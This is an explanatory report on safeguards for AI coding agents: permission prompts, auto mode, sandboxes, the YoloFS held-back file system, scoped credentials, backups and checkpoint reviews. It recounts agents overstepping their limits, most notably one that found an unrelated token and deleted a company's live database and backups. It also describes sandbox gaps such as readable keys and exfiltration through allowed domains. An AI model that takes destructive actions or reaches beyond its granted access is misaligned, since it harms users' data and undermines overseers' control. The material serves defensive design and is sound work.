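Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. Users had to turn it on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation in late September, sessions on Enterprise plans, with API keys or through cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock still started in Manual mode.

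That distinction no longer applies. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, the default now covers interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions with older models that don't support auto mode and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

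Users can switch modes during a terminal session by pressing Shift+Tab, or set `defaultMode` to keep Manual mode for later sessions. Administrators can choose the starting mode for their organisation or turn auto mode off completely.

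## Limiting and undoing the effects of unreviewed actions

Permission prompts and classifiers work only if a person or a model recognises a harmful action before it runs, but some protections work even if neither does. A sandbox keeps commands away from most of the computer and the internet, and a narrow credential lets the agent change only what its task requires. Held-back changes and backups let the user undo damage afterwards, but somebody still has to notice it in time.

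### What a sandbox restricts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The sandbox limits which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and every program it starts. If `npm run build` starts a script that tries to overwrite a file in the user's home directory, the write fails even if nobody has read the script.

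Sandboxed commands have no direct internet connection. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of allowed addresses. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new address.

Anthropic stresses that a sandbox needs to limit both network access and file changes. A command with unrestricted network access could send the user's login keys to an attacker. A command that can change any file could tamper with the system outside the sandbox and so regain network access.

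In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but it doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox contained or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It also doesn't say how many employees the figure covers or what they were working on. The figure predates auto mode, which leaves fewer prompts for a sandbox to remove.

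Reducing prompts can also leave more harmful actions unreviewed. If sandboxed commands run without approval, the user gives up the chance to review commands that could damage the project in exchange for a firm limit on damage outside it.

### What stays exposed

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell. Anthropic lists several other parts of a session that run outside it:

| Part of the session | Does the shell sandbox restrict it? | What limits it otherwise |
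|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes | Permission rules and modes also apply |
| Built-in tools that read files, edit files or fetch web pages | No | Permission rules for paths and web addresses |
| MCP servers, hooks and monitors that plugins add | No | Nothing, once they are running |
| Clicks and typing on the user's desktop | No | A permission prompt for each application |

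According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working directory, but they can read almost the whole computer, including the folders where developers keep login keys and cloud passwords. They also inherit the session's environment variables, which are named values that often contain passwords for online services. Users can block access to the folders and remove many of these passwords by changing the default settings.

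Data could leak through any address the user allows. The proxy checks the name of the site but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the user allows `github.com` so that the agent can download code, a command may be able to upload private files there too. Anthropic warns of this risk with broad domains, and also warns that checking the name doesn't guarantee which server a command reaches.

A sandbox also doesn't hide files from the company that runs the model, because whatever Claude reads goes to Anthropic or another provider.

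The user can close the gaps in the table by running all of Claude Code inside a boundary. The boundary can be a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a preview tool that applies the same kind of limits to the entire program. Anthropic tells users to always do this in bypass mode. For auto mode, it describes the boundary as an extra layer of protection, but it says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work in either mode.

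Even a boundary around the whole session doesn't protect a project that the agent can write to. If the agent changes a build script inside a container and the developer later runs that script on their own machine, the container no longer limits what the script can do. Anthropic advises people who use its runtime unattended to review the folders they left writable.

### When the sandbox blocks ordinary work

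A sandbox blocks everything outside its boundary, including things that legitimate commands need. Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's shell sandbox, and some cloud tools fail in it on a Mac. Zhong and colleagues also report sandboxes blocking builds and access to graphics processors.

When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. Sandboxing was supposed to replace such prompts, and this one may be harder to refuse because the command has just failed and approval looks like the fix. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated requests like this push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

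The researchers also gave Codex 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. Codex first ran each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked to run it outside to finish the task. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do. A harmless build that needed something outside the sandbox would have led to much the same prompt, so the sandbox failure does little to help a reviewer tell a destructive command from a harmless one.

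Anthropic lets users turn these requests off. A command that doesn't work in the sandbox then fails. Users can also exempt a tool, but every later command that uses it will run outside the sandbox. If the tool only needs to write to one extra folder, Anthropic recommends giving the sandbox write access to that folder instead. Any such exception stays in effect, so it belongs in the same regular review as the allow rules.

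### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Damage inside the boundary can be permanent. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and in 40% the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Version control helps recover files it tracks, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

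YoloFS, the researchers' experimental file system for Linux, stores every change an agent makes to a file separately and leaves the original alone. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, while programs outside its session still read the old files. At the end, the user gets a list of files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and either commits the changes to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't commit or discard them itself.

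By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If a command deletes two documents it shouldn't have, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version, so the agent can restore it if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what went wrong.

Holding back changes can't protect a secret that a program has already read. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command opens a file in a sensitive location, such as the home directory. For example, if a script from a malicious package tries to read the user's login key during a build, YoloFS pauses the script and shows a prompt that names the key. The user can answer just for that occasion or save a rule for the file or folder, which lets them build up rules as they work instead of writing a complete policy in advance. If the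 user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

A rule about a file also stays useful when the agent words its next command differently. In the researchers' tests, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple file operations, so a rule for the exact command would probably never match again.

### How well YoloFS worked in tests

Zhong and colleagues used the same 11 tasks to test whether agents would notice and reverse hidden damage. Each task was routine, such as formatting code or cleaning up build files, but the command also deleted or overwrote files it shouldn't have. In some tasks the agent could read the script beforehand, while in others the command was a compiled program.

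Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, the same agent undid the damage on its own in 8 tasks, although the researchers hadn't told it to look for damage. In one of these, it saw that a code-checking command had deleted two files, judged this unusual for such a tool and went back to the earlier snapshot.

In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes but accepted them because they seemed to fit the task. For example, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and Claude treated this as normal. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them before they reached the real disk.

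No users took part in the test, so it can't show how often they would have rejected the changes. Someone who gets a list of changed files at the end of a long session might approve it as quickly as any other prompt. The researchers also kept the projects to 10 to 41 lines of code so that the agent could detect unexpected effects more easily. In a large project, one build can change hundreds of files, and two wrong deletions among them would be much easier to miss.

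The second test measured how often the harnesses interrupted the user during ordinary work. It had 112 tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or deleting. The overall figures in the table include some tasks that accessed outside files through links.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Prompts per task, inside the project | Prompts per task, outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
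| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of Claude Code's approval prompts without reducing the agent's success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user. Codex's sandbox prompted just as rarely, so YoloFS's advantage over it is that the user can reject the changes afterwards.

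The count leaves out the final review. If the user reviewed the changes after each of these small tasks, YoloFS would average 1.4 interactions, more than Claude Code's 0.9. In a long session, one review could replace dozens of prompts, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test long sessions with users. They also compared YoloFS with a version of Claude Code that asked about most shell commands, so the saving over auto mode would be smaller.

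### A deleted database and an overly broad token

YoloFS can't hold back a deletion on somebody else's server. There, the user's protection depends on what the agent's credentials allow and how the service handles deletion. In April 2026, neither gave enough protection to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is an account by Crane, the founder of the company affected. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses,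 but it also allowed deletion. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it, but when people arrived the next morning to collect rental cars, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

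Crane also published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what caused it.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab writes that customers could limit one to a single project, or to one environment within it, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

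Whether the deletion could be undone depended on how the agent requested it. Railway kept volumes deleted on its website recoverable for 48 hours, but deleted them immediately when the request went directly to its API. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains this difference to another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane confirmed this. Abdelwahab doesn't explain exactly how Railway did it, but notes that the company keeps separate copies off site in case of disaster. Crane couldn't have counted on those copies, because Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming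 interface and to backups.

Several safeguards could have prevented or reversed the loss even if nobody noticed the request. Railway would probably have refused the request if the token had covered only the staging environment. If every deletion route had a 48-hour delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself. A recent backup in a separate account would have survived the deletion.

A sandbox might not have helped. Under Claude Code's defaults, for example, a sandboxed command could have read the token from the file. If the user had already allowed Railway's address for ordinary work, the deletion request would have gone through.

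### Keeping credentials and backups out of reach

Limiting a token reduces what an agent can do with it, and keeping the token away from the agent reduces the risk that it will leak. Anthropic's Claude Code does both in its cloud sessions. The user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, so malicious code that takes control of the sandbox would find no GitHub token there to steal. Git works inside the sandbox with a limited credential. A proxy checks each request, for instance to make sure that a push goes only to the branch set for the session, and then adds the real token.

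Backups need similar separation, because an agent whose credentials can delete a backup may delete it along with the original. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code clean up duplicate resources on Amazon's cloud, and one command deleted a course platform's live database and its automatic snapshots. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused his automation to misidentify what was safe to delete.

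In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev writes that the agent announced the command that deleted the database before running it, and that he let it run because the reasoning looked logical. Amazon found a snapshot he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev now keeps extra backups that the tool managing his servers doesn't control. Every night, a program restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This test is worth copying, because a backup that looks fine may still fail when somebody tries to use it.

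He also turned on deletion protection but acknowledges that a command can switch it off. An agent might run that command if it treats the protection as a fault to fix, as the models in Lim and Neo's simulations often did with read-only files. The protection is much stronger if the agent's account lacks permission to change it.

### Effects that nobody can undo

Undoing an action means restoring the state that existed before it. Some effects cannot be undone, and the user can only try to limit their consequences.

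| What the agent did | What the user can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a local file | Discard the held-back change or restore a snapshot | Very little, if no other program has used the changed version |
| Deleted a remote database | Cancel the deletion during a delay, or restore a backup | The interruption, and the loss of data newer than the backup |
| Leaked a password or key | Replace it | Anything somebody did with it before then |
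| Leaked private records | Warn the people affected | Somebody else has the records |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Made a payment | Ask for a refund | The money, if the recipient refuses |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and online services could follow YoloFS's principle of making changes reversible where possible and checking irreversible ones before they happen. A service's design affects which actions are reversible, as the two ways of deleting a volume at Railway show. Users can also keep some of an agent's work reversible by allowing it only to save emails as drafts or add payments to a queue until somebody releases them.

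Even a reversible change can be undone only for a limited time. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% hadn't noticed at all. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, since people rarely report what they haven't seen. A 48-hour delay doesn't help someone who discovers a missing table after a week. An older backup may still contain the table, but restoring the whole database from it would discard everything newer.

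Recovery also doesn't reverse what happened in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday renting out cars without records of their recent bookings.

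## Choosing what to ask people and testing the result

Rules, sandboxes and automated reviewers can settle most of an agent's requests without interrupting anyone. A person still has to answer some questions, often because the answer depends on facts that aren't in the conversation. For example, only the user may know that a customer has agreed to a new price, or that a colleague still needs an old branch. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply this missing information. They cite experiments on vaguely worded software tasks in which letting agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%.

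Users can answer such a question from what they know. Most permission prompts instead require them to spot a danger in a command, which people do badly in the middle of other work.

### Questions worth a person's attention

A prompt is useful only if the user might either approve or refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were relatively willing to grant read-only access, while 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which is full control of the computer. For people with views this firm, an allow or deny rule gives the same result without interrupting them, and a deny rule also prevents them from approving the action in a hurry. Prompts are more useful for deletion. Most respondents (69.2%) were less willing to allow it than other actions, but only 23.4% ruled it out, so for many people the answer depends on what the agent would delete.

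Prompts also differ in how many a person has to answer for each harmful action they stop. If p is the share of prompts that are harmful and d is the detection rate, the average is:

prompts answered per harmful action refused = 1 ÷ (p × d)

If 1 in 500 approval prompts is for a harmful action and people catch 13.6% of those, they answer about 3,700 prompts for each harmful action they refuse. If 1 in 20 is for a harmful action and people catch 60%, they answer about 33 for each refusal. The 1-in-500 and 1-in-20 rates are hypothetical, but the example shows why it helps to ask only in risky situations.

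*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes which actions some of Anthropic's customers don't leave to auto mode. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reviews what Claude writes about a colleague's code before it goes out.

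All three customers keep a person involved when an action affects other people or live systems, where a mistake is hard to undo. Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts, which don't include a count of the mistakes their reviews caught.

### Actions, plans, checkpoints and finished work

A person can review an agent's work at several points, and each point makes some problems easier to see than others.

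| What the person reviews | What they can judge | What they may miss | What a refusal can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One command or edit before it runs | Harm that builds up over several steps | That action |
| The plan | The whole approach before work starts | Details the agent settles later, and departures from the plan | The approach |
| Checkpoints within the task | The steps since the last check | Effects outside the work on display | Further steps that build on a mistake |
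| The finished work | The result as a whole | What the agent did along the way | Use of the result |

Many practitioners combine these methods. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they review changes step by step, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits before the agent starts. The largest share, 69.2%, said they interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary, which works only if they are watching at the right moment.

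Reviewing finished work suits tasks whose results take effect only after a separate step. The Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Nothing in them would reach the main code until somebody merged it. But a pull request shows only the proposed code, so the engineer wouldn't have learned from it if the agent had also sent an email or copied a password at 2 a.m. This kind of review therefore also needs limits on what the agent can do while it runs.

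### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that users scrutinise plans more, which may be true, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't prove that they review plans better.

A plan covers many actions, so it offers more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps, independently of each other, and rejects any plan that contains such a step. For a plan with n steps:

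share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 steps, this comes to 39%. Users could therefore produce the whole gap while scrutinizing every step equally. This is only one possible explanation, because real objections aren't independent and Anthropic doesn't report how long the plans were.

Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. A user can reject a safe plan because they want the agent to write the tests first or leave one file alone. Neither rejection rate measures how much harm people caught. The two rates may also come from different people and tasks, since users may ask for a plan mainly when the work is difficult.

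There are still reasons to expect people to review plans better than permission prompts. A plan appears once, before the work begins, when the user is already thinking about what they want. Wang and colleagues propose moving questions to this stage to reduce later interruptions. A fair test would put the same unwanted step into a plan for some people and into a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group noticed it.

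Even a careful reader of a plan can't catch a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. "Delete the branches we no longer need" may be a sensible step, but the agent could choose the wrong branches an hour later, so the deletion itself still needs a check, even after someone has approved the plan.

### Checking partway through a task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested checkpoints within a task. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on jobs such as planning a trip and editing a picture. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When a result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

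Frequent checks take up the user's time, while rare ones leave more to search and redo after an error. The researchers' model balances these costs. If the user last confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

time to check step j
+ P(no error) × expected time from step j to the end
+ the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × (time to find and correct the error + time to redo steps m to j + expected time from step m − 1 to the end)

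A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. The probabilities depend on the agent's reliability. In the shopping task, for example, the researchers assumed eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so the agent would complete about 34% of runs without an error.

The main study had 48 participants and used simulated agents for shopping, picture editing and a cooking game. Participants did similar tasks both with checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them.

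Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent made an error early and about 2% when it made one in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The savings shrank because a later error leaves fewer steps to redo. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because participants had to think about only the most recent steps.

The comparison used runs that contained an error, so the saving would probably be smaller with an agent that usually gets everything right. In the model, users always recognise a mistake when they check. That assumption is more plausible for the experiment than for permission prompts, because participants had a clear goal to compare the result with. An item missing from a shopping list, for example, is easier to spot than a harmful side effect of a build command.

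Most participants (83%) agreed that checkpoints helped prevent harmful errors, but the study measured time and preference, not harm. The agents' mistakes, such as picking up a tomato instead of an onion, were also easy to correct. But if an agent emailed the wrong person, a checkpoint one step later would be too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

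A sensible schedule might therefore have one check early on and another just before the first irreversible action. The agent repairing a nightly report could check in after it finds that the disk is full, and again before it deletes anything to make room. Users may not choose these moments well on their own. Many participants thought shopping was too simple to need frequent checks, even though the agent often failed at it.

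### The choices that products offer

Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. They found that 16 of the products let users set limits on what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let users write policies. None of the products labels data as trusted or untrusted, or has a model check each action against the user's original request, though both ideas appear in the research literature.

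Each of the common mechanisms has a weakness. Approval prompts require constant attention. Limits tend to widen as users click "always allow", and only two of the products offered a way to narrow them again. Policies in ordinary language are easy to write but often depend on the agent to obey them. Wang and colleagues conclude that no existing approach gives strong protection with little effort.

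They base this on their own judgement of each approach and did not measure how much protection each one gives. They rate approval prompts as strong because each sensitive action needs consent, but consent gives little protection if the person approves nearly every dangerous command. They also treat the products' reliance on people as evidence that human approval works best. That argument has weakened since Claude Code made auto mode, whose classifier checks actions against what the user asked for, its default.

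*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Michael and Roesner tried the agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. Codex, for example, let users turn its automated reviewer on or off for a whole session, but not for particular tools.

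Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, although Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke its access to a folder in an existing session.

They also set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking them. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the request as not requiring approval. A draft is easy to delete, but a user who relied on the setting's name would have overestimated how much the prompts covered.

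### What a useful prompt contains

Suppose the agent repairing the report asks to run `cleanup.sql`, a file of database commands. The file name reveals almost nothing about the effect. A better prompt might contain:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Run `cleanup.sql` on the live database |
| Effect | Deletes 41,200 rows from the `customers` table |
| Reversibility | Last night's backup contains these rows, but restoring it would lose today's orders |
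| Fit with the request | You asked to "get the nightly report running again" and didn't mention customer data |
| Possible answers | Allow once; refuse this command; refuse any deletion of customer data; stop the task |

An approval prompt should state the action's effect. The description should come from a trial run or the harness's own records where possible, because an agent that misunderstands a command will also describe it wrongly. Even a clear description doesn't prevent all mistaken approvals. The prompts in Yan's experiment explained each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, but people who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the overreach. They approved 88.2% of the calls to the airport and 20.6% of the public posts about the user's trip, although nobody had requested either. They may have judged whether an action seemed helpful rather than whether they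 had asked for it.

An approval prompt should quote the user's own words so that they can compare the action with what they asked for. A model could also judge whether the action fits the request, but it might be wrong, and the quotation lets the user check its judgment. The agent's own justification is better left out or clearly labelled, because phone users refused requests only about half as often when the app gave a reason.

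Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action is reversible and which recovery method is available, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. The word "reversible" alone can mislead, because a backup may be old or a recovery period short. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. The action would also go ahead if the user had left the desk, so a countdown would be a poor choice for deleting customer data.

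Salerno and colleagues recommend letting the user refuse an agent's approach, not only a single action. This broader refusal works reliably only if the system enforces it, for instance by removing the agent's permission to delete customer rows. If the button only sends the agent a message, its label should make that clear. Otherwise the user may stop watching for the agent trying to delete the same data another way.

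Some systems learn from past answers to reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues cite one that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But a system that perfectly predicted the testers in Anthropic's study would approve 86.4% of the dangerous commands, as they did. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so they aren't good evidence of what the user wants. Yan proposes a more cautious system. After several similar answers, it would suggest a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, and the user would decide whether to adopt it.

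These recommendations come mostly from interviews and experiments with other prompts, and none tested a prompt with all five parts. The closest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues' test of a ledger, which improved detection but doubled the time per decision. That extra time is acceptable for a few important questions but not for hundreds of routine ones.

### Planting harmless test prompts

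An organisation can estimate its own coverage with the audit described earlier, which traces each harmful effect back to its gates. It can use the same scratch project to test refusals, by turning down a request and checking whether the agent causes the same effect another way.

Measuring detection requires requests that people should refuse. A team could adapt Anthropic's method of swapping the text of a real prompt as follows:

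1. **Get agreement.** Tell people that some prompts will be tests, but not when to expect them. Don't use the results to rank individuals, because people might then refuse everything to protect their scores.
2. **Write realistic requests.** Include some that go slightly beyond the task as well as obvious dangers. Pair each with a similar but harmless request, so that the test also measures false positives.
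3. **Choose the moment at random.** Decide the test's position before the session starts. Keep tests rare, because people who see one every few minutes will look for them.
4. **Record the prompt count.** Note the answer, the time it took and how many prompts the person had already seen in that session.
5. **Return to the real work.** Reveal the test immediately and show the request it replaced, so that nobody approves or refuses that request by accident.

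The team can then compare how often people detect planted requests early in a session and after many prompts. Small samples give only rough estimates. If people refuse 4 of 30 planted requests, the detection rate is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, the team would need about 100 tests early in sessions and 100 late. Ten people who each saw one test a week would take about 20 weeks to complete them.

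Planted prompts show whether people catch the kinds of request the team thought to write, but not how they would respond to a danger nobody on the team anticipated.

### A worked calculation

If an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and every refusal holds, the number stopped is 100 × coverage × detection rate. The table uses figures from studies described earlier, including the 64% coverage in AmPermBench.

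| Coverage | Detection rate | Source of the detection rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 9 |
| 64% | 29.7% | Auto mode on AmPermBench | 19 |
| 64% | 89% | Auto mode on Anthropic's planted commands | 57 |
| 100% | 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 14 |

When the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, showing them every harmful action instead of 64% stops 5 more out of every 100. Raising detection to 89% while still showing them 64% stops 48 more. Once detection is that high, showing the reviewer more of the harmful actions matters much more, and including the remaining 36% would stop another 32.

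The same method can show when fewer prompts would help. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would turn 100 prompts into 16. Suppose people detect 17% of harmful requests in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, in line with the results for Anthropic's testers. If harmful requests are spread evenly through the session, they detect 11% over 100 prompts.

| Prompts in the session | Coverage | Detection rate | Harmful actions stopped, of 100 |
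|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 11% | 7 |
| 16, including all the harmful requests | 64% | 17% | 11 |
| 16, chosen at random | 10% | 17% | 2 |

Cutting prompts therefore helps only if the remaining ones still include most of the harmful requests. In this example, the benefit disappears if the cut removes more than about 35% of the harmful requests that used to reach the person. The table doesn't account for sandboxing, which may make some of those requests harmless by containing their effects.

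These inputs come from tests with different tasks, reviewers and kinds of harm, so the results illustrate the method but can't be used to predict how a real system will perform. To make that prediction, a team has to use the same kinds of harmful action from its own work to measure coverage, detection and the share of refusals that hold.
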